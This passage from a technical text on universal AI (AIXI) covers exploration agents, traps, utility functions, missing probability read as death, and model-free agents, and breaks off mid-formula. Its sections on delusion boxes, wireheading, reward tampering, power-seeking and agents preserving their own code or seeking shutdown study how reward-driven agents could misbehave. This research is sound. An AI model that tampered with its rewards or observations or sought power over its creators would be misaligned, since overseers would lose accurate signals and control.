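### Replacing reward with information

A better explorer would look where it expects to learn something. The French researcher Laurent Orseau designed knowledge-seeking agents that do nothing else. They keep AIXI's predictor and its method of planning, but maximise information where AIXI maximises reward. If a history $h$ continues with the events $h'$, the information gain is

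$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(hh')\,\ln\frac{w_\nu(hh')}{w_\nu(h)},$$

which measures how far $h'$ has moved the agent's weights on its hypotheses. As before, the unit is the nat.

Leike and Hutter distinguish this agent from another version that maximises entropy gain. The difference matters when the world involves chance. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, each toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats but an information gain of zero, because the result doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis about the coin. An agent that wants to learn about its environment should therefore ignore the coin.

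The expected information gain of a plan $\alpha$ also equals the error that the agent expects in its own predictions about $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^\alpha_\nu\,\|\,P^\alpha_\xi\big).$$

Here $P^\alpha_\nu$ is the probability distribution over what would happen if the agent followed $\alpha$ in environment $\nu$, and $P^\alpha_\xi$ is the mixture's prediction. The error can be zero only if every hypothesis that still has weight agrees about $\alpha$. An agent that can learn nothing from any plan therefore predicts the results of all plans accurately, including those it never carries out. Knowledge-seeking agents reach this state in the limit, so unlike AIXI, they learn their environment fully. They still cannot distinguish two environments that would look the same from now on whatever they did.

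The agent eventually runs out of things to learn because its initial uncertainty is finite. If its prior has an entropy of 10 bits, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its life. This argument requires finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ with a small $\varepsilon > 0$, which decrease slightly faster with complexity than the usual $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

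### Agents that switch between reward and information

In his 2013 thesis, Tor Lattimore combined AIXI with a knowledge-seeking agent to make BayesExp, which Leike later revised. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but when the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it explores like a knowledge-seeking agent for a period whose length depends on its horizon. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually explores any uncertainty that remains, but these periods become rarer because there is only a limited amount of information to gain. BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

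Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), also seeks information but never commits itself to a whole period of exploration. At each step it considers plans of every length $m$. For each length, it looks at the most informative plan starting now, and at those it could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago and might still be following. It takes the next action of each such plan with probability

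$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,\mathbf{E}[\mathrm{IG}]\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability it takes the action that AIXI would take. The first term is a cap. There are at most $m$ plans of length $m$ to consider, so their caps add up to at most $1/(m(m+1))$, which is 1/2 for one-step plans, 1/6 for two-step plans and 1/12 for three-step plans. All the caps together sum to 1.

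Inq never stops testing the lever that may start to give reward, though it tests it less and less often. AIXI gave up on that lever for good after a failed try at step 100, which left a probability of 1/103 that it would ever give reward. By step 1,000, the probability that the right lever has started to give reward since that try is about 0.009, so another try would yield an expected 0.05 nats of information. If $\eta = 1$, Inq tries it at that step with a probability of about 5%, counting only one-step plans. If it again gets nothing, the probability that the lever will ever give reward falls to 1/1,003, and the chance of a further one-step test never rises above 0.8%.

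Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. The information Inq expects to gain from $m$-step plans must shrink to zero. If it kept returning to some fixed positive level, Inq would complete such plans infinitely often and gain unlimited information, which its finite prior entropy makes impossible. As the expected gain shrinks, Inq explores with lower probability and its predictions for every $m$-step plan become accurate, so it can choose the best one.

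On-policy convergence guarantees accurate predictions only for the agent's own behaviour. Inq extends that behaviour to include every informative plan with some probability, which requires no change to the predictor.

The proof needs a bounded horizon because it shows that predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but not for a number that keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

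### Agents that explore by the way they plan

Two other designs have no information term. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights. It acts as if that environment were the true one for one effective horizon, a period that covers nearly all of the discount weight on future rewards, and then draws again. The true environment keeps some weight, so the agent draws it infinitely often and learns what the best policy leads to. Hypotheses that predict even higher rewards lose their weight when the agent tests them.

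Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is optimal in mean in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. They left open whether it is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues describe it as such. It is not strongly optimal, because it commits to a plan and follows it even when changing course would be better. In Leike and colleagues' example, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and a detour with no reward may open a better path from some unknown step onwards. The agent can never rule this out, so it keeps drawing environments in which the path is open. After the first step of the detour it would do better to turn back, but it carries on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would solve the problem, given strong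 assumptions about discounting.

Thompson sampling can explore far more than the agent's own beliefs justify. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.95, while exactly one of 100 others gives 1 and the rest give nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever and loses 0.05 per step compared with the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses 1 on each failed try.

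Enough exploration to repair AIXI in the long run may also barely lower the agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence score. If the class of hypotheses contains the universal mixture $\xi$, a designer can give $\xi$ a prior weight close to 1. The agent then acts like AIXI most of the time and explores only rarely, when it draws a different hypothesis. Leike and colleagues point out that such an agent can score close to the maximum and still be optimal in mean.

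Optimistic agents act on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence has not refuted. An optimist who doesn't know whether a lever gives a reward of 0 or 1 pulls it at once, and either gets the reward or learns that it was wrong. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes optimism as simpler than the other strategies, but weakly optimal only in a restricted set of environments. In the class of all computable environments, some unrefuted hypothesis always predicts the maximum reward for one more strange sequence of actions, so an agent with unlimited optimism would never stop exploring.

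| Agent | What triggers exploration | How long it lasts | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts (Lattimore and Hutter) | A coin toss with probability $1/t$ | About $\log t$ steps | Weak optimality in deterministic environments with geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Expected information gain above a falling threshold | A period tied to the horizon | Weak optimality if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
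| Thompson sampling | Drawing an environment that recommends something untested | One effective horizon | Optimality in mean, but not strong optimality |
| Optimism | A favourable hypothesis that recommends something untested | Until the evidence refutes it | Weak optimality in restricted classes |
| Inq | A coin toss whose probability depends on expected information gain | Any length, with a new choice at every step | Strong optimality if the horizon is bounded |

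Cohen and colleagues compared three of these agents in simulated mazes, using approximations that looked six steps ahead. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well in a 10-by-10 maze, but Inq and BayesExp, which seek information, did better in a 20-by-20 maze. When Thompson sampling drew an environment whose reward was more than six steps away, no plan looked better than any other, so it wandered at random. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit unexplored cells. The test supports the idea of exploring for information, but exploration is easy in a maze with one source of reward and no danger.

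### Traps and the destruction theorem

An agent that destroys itself at step 1 and gets zero reward forever is strongly optimal. No policy could do better from that point on, so its shortfall is zero. All of these definitions compare the agent with the best it can still do, not with what it could have done had it acted differently earlier.

Regret is the total reward an agent has lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. In an environment with traps, regret can grow in proportion to time, because one mistake can reduce the reward at every later step. Leike and colleagues prove that any agent that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time if the environment is recoverable and the discount function is well behaved. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has acted badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy loses less and less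 value by having started late.

This condition is hard to meet with geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery. Even environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can always return to states it has left, don't generally meet it. They meet it if the agent's horizon grows without limit, for example in proportion to the square root of its age. Inq can't use this solution because its guarantee requires a bounded horizon.

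If the environment isn't recoverable, exploration can be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that, for every strongly optimal agent, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. The proof relies on a "No Heaven Assumption" that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum.

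An event is accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps occurring, and in that situation some computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For a robot that operates near a cliff, the event might be falling off, the situation standing at the edge, and the plan taking two steps forward.

The proof starts by showing that a strongly optimal agent must try every such plan infinitely often. Suppose the robot steps off the cliff exactly 50 times, survives, and never does it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st attempt and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The robot would act identically in that environment and miss the reward, so it wouldn't be strongly optimal there. The same reasoning applies if it stops after any other number of attempts. If each fall has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying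 the robot, its chance of surviving 10,000 falls is about 0.005%, and that chance approaches zero as the number of falls grows.

The theorem for weakly optimal agents is almost the same, except that it requires the dangerous situation to recur in a fixed share of all steps. The same result holds for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq even without the No Heaven Assumption.

The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" when it can no longer be destroyed. This is hard to achieve just by making the world safe, because a fence that the robot could climb would leave the cliff accessible. If a machine that can act freely in the physical world lost every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, it would probably lose most of its other abilities too, so the word is less loaded than it might seem.

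A better objection is that the theorem puts no limit on when the agent tries the fatal plan. An agent could do useful work for a very long time first, just as it might take a very long time to become optimal. The theorem also applies to agents that must do well in every computable environment. A designer could remove the reason to jump by excluding worlds in which the 51st fall leads to paradise, but would then need to know which possibilities are safe to exclude.

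AIXI does not have to keep exploring, since it may decide that the risk is not worth it. This looked like a defect when the right lever had started to give rewards, but it seems sensible when exploring could mean falling off a cliff.

### Exploring with a mentor

One remedy is to let someone else choose the experiments. The same paper introduces Mentee, an agent that hands control to a mentor whenever Inq would explore. The probability of doing so depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about both the environment and the mentor's policy. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, then with probability 1, its probability of asking for help goes to zero and it does at least as well as the mentor in the limit.

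In a simulated test, each cell of a 10 by 10 maze had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it asked for help in about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee because it could ask the mentor, which alone knew where the traps were, but a mentor is meant to provide such knowledge.

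Mentee gives up on learning its environment fully. It learns to predict the results of its own behaviour and the mentor's, but it may never learn the effects of actions that neither of them takes. It also isn't guaranteed to be safe, because it can still fall into a trap if it generalises badly when acting on its own judgement. Other proposals restrict the agent to actions from which it can probably return, have it practise in simulation, or penalise risk. All of these approaches add something that AIXI's predictor and planner don't provide, such as a trusted teacher or prior knowledge of what is dangerous.

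### Is the explorer a third part?

BayesExp and Inq leave the predictor and planner unchanged and add a rule for switching to exploration. The rule needs the posterior to calculate information gain and the horizon to decide how far ahead to look. It is still as separate as the planner, which also needs the predictor. The exploration rule can therefore be defined separately, and the random bursts work even without the posterior, although in deterministic worlds and extremely slowly. Thompson sampling and optimism fit this description less well, because they change which environment the planner plans for.

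The guarantees are less modular than the formulas. Inq's theorem still holds if we replace its prior with any other that has finite entropy and includes the true environment, but the proofs for both Inq and BayesExp fail if we replace geometric discounting with Hutter's more far-sighted kind. An engineer who had already chosen the planner's horizon would therefore have to check that a standard explorer was compatible with it before adding one.

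The designs also differ in whether the agent's goal shapes what it learns. An information seeker investigates everything it can still reach, so two such agents with opposite goals would eventually make the same predictions about the same surroundings. Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be best in some environment it considers possible, and Leike and colleagues note that in some classes of environments it never learns about the other policies. Adding an information seeker therefore makes an agent's knowledge less dependent on its goal, even when it has to act to learn.

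The same independence makes the information seeker dangerous. Inq calculates what it would learn by stepping off a cliff, but its rule for exploring ignores what it would lose. A rule that included the possible loss would have to weigh it against the benefit of knowing more. Expectimax already makes that comparison, and it led AIXI to stop exploring. Adding a separate explorer is therefore reasonable when mistakes can be undone, but otherwise the decision to explore has to depend on the goal or on a mentor who already knows which actions are dangerous.

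## Whether the agent's goal can be stated apart from its model of the world

Exploration that takes possible losses into account depends on the agent's goal. AIXI's formula has no separate term for a goal, because the universal mixture $\xi$ predicts the rewards and the planner only adds them up.

### One posterior for the task and the world

Suppose a robot in a kitchen can make tea or coffee and considers two environments equally likely. In a tea household, three out of four boxes in the cupboard contain tea, and the residents reward a cup of tea with probability 0.8. In a coffee household, one out of four boxes contains tea, and the residents reward a cup of tea with probability 0.2. The robot opens a box and finds tea. It then makes a cup of tea and gets a reward.

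| What the robot has seen | Probability of a tea household | Probability that making tea earns a reward | Probability that the next box contains tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A box of tea | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| A box of tea, then a reward for making tea | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Finding the box brought no reward, but it changed what the robot expects the residents to reward. The later reward changed what the robot expects to find in the cupboard. Each percept updates a single set of weights, which we can't divide into beliefs about the task and beliefs about the world.

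The planner still specifies which part of the percept is the reward, that more reward is better, and how much weight later rewards get. These are the same in both households. In this narrow sense every AIXI has the same goal, and the predictor has to learn whatever distinguishes one task from another.

This separation is partly a matter of convenience, since Legg and Hutter let the environment interpret its own state as a reward only to keep their model simple. In humans the interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain, so they consider whether it should be part of the agent. But they worry that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

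### Utilities over histories

To take the goal out of the percept, a designer can write a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the best policy is then the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P^\pi_\xi(h)\,u(h),$$

where $P^\pi_\xi(h)$ is the probability of history $h$ if the agent follows $\pi$ and the mixture is right. In the kitchen, $u$ might count how often the robot makes tea and then sees a full cup. The residents' tastes become a fact about the world like any other, and a designer who prefers coffee can change $u$ without touching $\xi$.

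In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to utilities of this kind, including for infinite histories. They are motivated partly by safety. They argue that an agent built to maximise reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, so they would like users to be able to specify the utility function as a separate module.

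Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function $u$ to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets $1-1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, and nothing if it never presses it. Whenever it plans to press, waiting one more step would earn more, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when $u$ is continuous.

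### When a hypothesis stops predicting

On this definition, the goal looks fully separate from the predictor. The difficulty is that some of AIXI's programs stop printing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can weed them all out. This can leave some probability missing after history $h$ and action $a$:

$$L_\xi(ha)=1-\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha).$$

A utility function defined only on infinite histories does not define a value for a history that stops, so we have to decide what the missing probability means.

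The probabilities that AIXI's model assigns to the next percept can sum to less than 1, and the missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's probability of dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy needs a history that ends in a percept. They prove that, under AIXI's usual value function, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever, because the missing branches add nothing to the sum of expected rewards.

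The other answer is that the missing probability represents ignorance. A program that stops printing has stopped making predictions, but this doesn't imply that the world will end. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider every probability distribution that keeps the probability the predictor has assigned and distributes the rest.

They give an example in which the two readings lead to different values. At each step an agent chooses a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. If it takes the risky action, the probability that it receives any percept is only 1/2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. Always playing safe is worth 1. On the death reading, always taking the risk is worth

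$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

so the agent should play safe.

For the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which the French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. We can calculate the ordinary expected value of a non-negative quantity $f$ by taking the probability that $f$ is at least $b$ and adding this up over all levels $b$. The Choquet integral does the same with probabilities that have gaps:

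$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

Missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation would reach that level. In the example, no reward is below 1, so the discounted total is certain to be at least 1. With probability 1/2 the agent receives a first reward of 2, which guarantees a total of at least 1.5. With probability 1/4 it receives two such rewards, which guarantees at least 1.75. The integral is

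$$1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\cdots=\tfrac43,$$

so now the agent should take the risk. The result is the lowest expected total over all the ways of filling the gaps. In the worst case the agent continues to receive 1 at every step, which is still better than the 0 of the death reading.

A third option is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The risky action then gives a certain reward of 2. The next table compares all three options and shows what happens if we subtract 2 from every reward, so that the safe action gives −1 and the risky action gives 0.

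| Treatment of missing probability | Safe, rewards 1 and 2 | Risky, rewards 1 and 2 | Safe, rewards −1 and 0 | Risky, rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices. On the death reading, it reverses them here because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values change. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards to make an agent shut itself down once it is capable enough to do so, but admit that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous.

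The death and ignorance readings agree if rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst possible continuation is then a reward of 0 forever. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so the standard theory does not require a choice between the two readings.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, as the Choquet integral does. The agent can't settle the matter from experience. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment with a 1/2 chance of death at each step and to an otherwise identical safe one. After surviving ten steps, it will put the odds in favour of safety at 1,024 to 1, even if the danger is real. Only its death would be evidence of the danger, and it can never observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's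 estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the history it experiences, although it may still believe that some action it has never taken would kill it.

The beliefs are the same in every row of the table, so the predictor alone can't determine how to value the probability missing from them. A designer can settle this by also assigning a utility to each history that stops, which Wyeth and Hutter's most general definition allows. But the designer then has to know that the predictor's probabilities can add up to less than one. If they always added up to one, there would be no missing probability to value.

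### Agents that can alter their own inputs

Even with no gaps, a utility over histories depends only on what the agent does and observes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a thought experiment in which a "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The box changes nothing at first, but as part of each action the agent can send it a program that changes the next observation before it arrives.

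Ring and Orseau compare four agents that predict and plan in the same way but have different utility functions and horizons.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
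| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently |

The agents have to learn about the box, but they don't have to be sure it exists. If the reward-seeking agent would otherwise earn 0.5 per step on average, it uses the box once it gives the box a probability above 2/3 of existing. The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so if the goal takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, a probability above 1/128 is enough.

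The reward-seeking agent can use the box to change its rewards and leave its other observations alone, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. All three understand the world correctly, including what the box does, and they use the box because their utility depends on its output.

The knowledge-seeking agent, which the previous section described as an explorer, gains little from the box. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from an output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau give informal arguments rather than full proofs, and their argument about this agent covers only a version that already knows its environment.

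A predictor differs from a prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded for predicting correctly. Suppose the world produces a random 0 or 1 at each step. Solomonoff's predictor learns to give each a probability of about 1/2, and no other forecast would be better. An agent that earns 1 for each correct guess gets about 1/2 per step by watching, but could get 1 per step by making the world produce only zeros. Both use the same prediction rule, but the agent also has a reason, not contained in that rule, to prefer a world that is easy to predict. To keep such a preference out of Scientist AI, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions.

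Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, since it gets the maximum reward for as long as it survives. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to avoid danger, but watching the world leads it to make wrong predictions.

### Goals that refer to the world

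If the trouble comes from valuing observations, we could try to value what causes them. Alex Mennen's post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) does this with a small change to AIXI's formula. It moves the sum of rewards inside the sum over programs and replaces it with a utility $u(q, a_{1:m})$, which depends on the program $q$ that runs the world and on the agent's actions:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

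A program in which the robot makes tea can now have a higher utility than one in which the robot only produces a picture of tea, even if both produce the same observations. Mennen concludes that the agent has no reason to deceive itself. A utility function over histories could also penalise using the box, because histories include actions, but Mennen expects the agent to exploit any flaw in the penalty.

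The drawback is that $u$ must assign a value to every program, even one that reproduces the observations perfectly but contains nothing we could identify as a cup. The robot's valuation also depends on how the predictor divides its weight between programs that no observation can tell apart. Suppose the program with real tea takes 100 bits, the one with a picture takes 103, and both give the same percepts whatever the robot does. The first will always have eight times the weight of the second. If only real tea has value, the robot values the result at 8/9 of a cup. With a reference machine that reversed the two lengths, it would value the result at 1/9. In ordinary AIXI this split doesn't affect any decision, because the two programs predict the same rewards.

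Hibbard (2011) gives a more practical version in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He notes that he cares about his dogs even when he can't see them, and judges from his mental model that they are resting in the kitchen. His agent likewise first infers the most probable model of its environment and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Nobody knows beforehand what the model will look like, so the designer describes what matters, for example with a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent looks for matching structures in its model.

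Hibbard says this approach can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment. It is easy in chess, where the designer can supply the whole model. The physical world lies between these two cases, and the agent fails if nothing in its model fits the description. Hibbard supports the approach with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it prevents self-delusion in general.

Designers could also let the agent learn the goal. In Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), as the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it from its history. The value of a policy is then

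$$\sum_h P^\pi_\xi(h)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h).$$

*Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (2016) uses rewards as evidence in this way, so that a reward for making tea suggests that people value tea. It also constrains the agent's actions to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward. The agent again learns its task from its percepts, as AIXI does, but the designer has to supply the rule $P(u\mid h)$ that determines what each history shows about the goal. If that rule treats a faked reward as good evidence, the incentive to tamper returns.

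Knowing and acting are cleanly separable only if a designer can state a goal about the world before the agent has learned anything, and that goal keeps its meaning when we swap the predictor for another that makes the same predictions. These requirements conflict if, for example, the goal is to make real tea, and a perfect imitation would produce the same percepts after every possible action. A goal that distinguishes the two depends on how the predictor represents the world, so swapping the predictor could change its meaning. A goal that doesn't distinguish them is only about percepts. If a test could reveal the difference, the designer can write that test into the goal, but this requires knowledge of the world that AIXI was supposed to start without.

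## Whether a universal agent needs a model of the world at all

If the meaning of a goal can depend on how an agent represents the world, it matters whether the agent needs to represent the world at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model. Many successful learning programs fit his view because they are model-free. They learn how much reward an action tends to bring without predicting what they will see. AIXI and the exploring agents that improve on it are model-based, since they predict percepts and use those predictions to plan. Until 2026, nobody had proved that a model-free agent could do nearly as well as possible in general environments.

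Two newer agents remove parts of AIXI. Self-AIXI keeps the model of the world but drops most of the planning, and AIQI drops both the model and the planning.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI searches all courses of action up to its horizon and starts the search again after every percept. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes this as wasteful. Game-playing programs such as MuZero avoid some of the waste by training a network to predict the moves their search selects, and the paper's agent, Self-AIXI, takes this idea much further.

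Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture of environments $\xi$ and a second mixture $\zeta$, which ranges over policies:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}).$$

The agent treats its own past actions as data, so Bayes' rule raises the weight $\omega$ of any policy that predicted them well. Let $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$ be the value the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Its rule is

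$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a).$$

The formula has a single maximisation, whereas expectimax has one for every step up to the horizon. The agent estimates that each choice is at least as good as the behaviour $\zeta$ predicted. As $\zeta$ learns to predict these choices, the agent can improve on them.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, but the proof needs two assumptions that others have questioned. One is that the class of policies behind $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which itself depends on $\zeta$. Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used reflective oracles to provide one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

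The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", is harder to justify. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the gap between the best possible value after history $h$ and the value of the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicts. The assumption is that, late enough in the agent's life,

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbf{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma.$$

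On the right side of the inequality, the agent takes its usual action, while on the left it takes whichever action leads to the largest gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap on the left must be less than 1.11 times the gap on the right. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases.

Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". He gives the example of an agent that wants to move to another island. It can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

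Suppose the home island gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the other island gives 1. Jumping in takes one step and gives no reward. Swimming then takes the agent straight to the other island, while sinking means it never gets any reward again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 0.5, so AIXI jumps. Self-AIXI values jumping at only $0.9q$, where $q$ is the probability its self-model gives to swimming. If $q$ is 0.5, it values jumping at 0.45 and stays. It would certainly swim if it were in the water, but because it never jumps, it never gets the data it needs to learn this.

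The disputed assumption fails in this example. The gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after staying and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after jumping, which is 1.25 times as large. For an agent that expects to stay, the ratio drops below 1.11 only if $q$ is above 5/9, and when $q$ is that high the agent jumps anyway. The assumption therefore rules out exactly the self-doubt that would keep Self-AIXI from matching AIXI.

Wyeth tried to replace it with a more transparent condition, that the agent assigns a high enough probability to its own continued good behaviour, but he later found a gap in his proof and marked the theorem as broken. He also points out that an agent can benefit from doubting itself. In one example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent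 that predicts its own actions can learn that it will misbehave there.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the proof by making Self-AIXI explore, taking a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at each step. They show that this version eventually comes close to optimal without the disputed assumption. On the island, a random jump eventually puts the agent in the water. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and there are two actions, it then swims with probability 0.95 and drowns with probability 0.05. Like the other asymptotic guarantees, this one is met whether the agent swims or drowns.

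### An agent that predicts only its returns

Kim and Lee's main result concerns Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), an agent without any model of the environment. AIQI applies universal induction to its own past returns to predict how much reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes each available action.

The return at step $t$ is

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

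where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps it between 0 and 1. AIQI rounds this down to one of $M$ levels and calls the result $z_t$. With $\gamma=1/2$ and $H=2$, for example, two rewards of 1 give a return of 0.75, which AIQI records as 0.7 if $M=10$.

To learn from past returns, the predictor needs to see them in the history. The difficulty is that a return becomes known only after the last of its $H$ rewards has arrived. At step 10, the agent can't yet know $z_9$, which depends on the reward at step 10. AIQI therefore inserts returns only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N=3$, it predicts $z_{10}$ from this sequence:

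$$\ldots\; a_7\,z_7\,e_7\;\;a_8\,e_8\;\;a_9\,e_9\;\;a_{10}\;\;?$$

The value of $z_7$ depends on the rewards at steps 7 and 8, so it is available in time. At step 11, the agent uses a second predictor, whose history contains the returns from steps 2, 5 and 8. At step 12, it uses a third. AIQI needs $N$ such predictors and uses them in rotation.

Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture, as in Solomonoff induction, but its hypotheses assign probabilities only to returns. If $\psi$ is the predictor whose turn it is, AIQI estimates the value of an action as the average return that $\psi$ expects:

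$$\hat Q(h_{<t},a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h_{<t}a).$$

With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. It doesn't simulate the environment or look ahead.

A return depends on what the agent does after its next action, so the correct hypothesis must describe the combined effect of the environment and AIQI's own policy. The grain-of-truth condition requires each mixture to contain this hypothesis, even though the policy depends on the mixtures. Reflective oracles again provide a class that meets the condition.

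Under this condition, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal. With probability 1, its shortfall eventually falls to $\varepsilon$ or below (in the limit) and stays there:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})\le\varepsilon.$$

The designer can choose any $\varepsilon$ above zero, but a smaller one requires finer rounding, a longer horizon and less exploration. For a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem's conditions give $\tau=0.001$, $M=1{,}000$, $H=66$ and $N=104$.

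The proof starts from the fact that predictions become accurate along the agent's own history. AIQI takes every possible action with probability at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so its predictions must also become accurate for short sequences of actions that it rarely takes. It then knows, for each situation that it might soon reach, which action is best if it afterwards behaves as usual. Call the most it could gain by changing a single action the one-step gap. Kim and Lee show that the full shortfall is at most

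$$\gamma^L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\delta_l,$$

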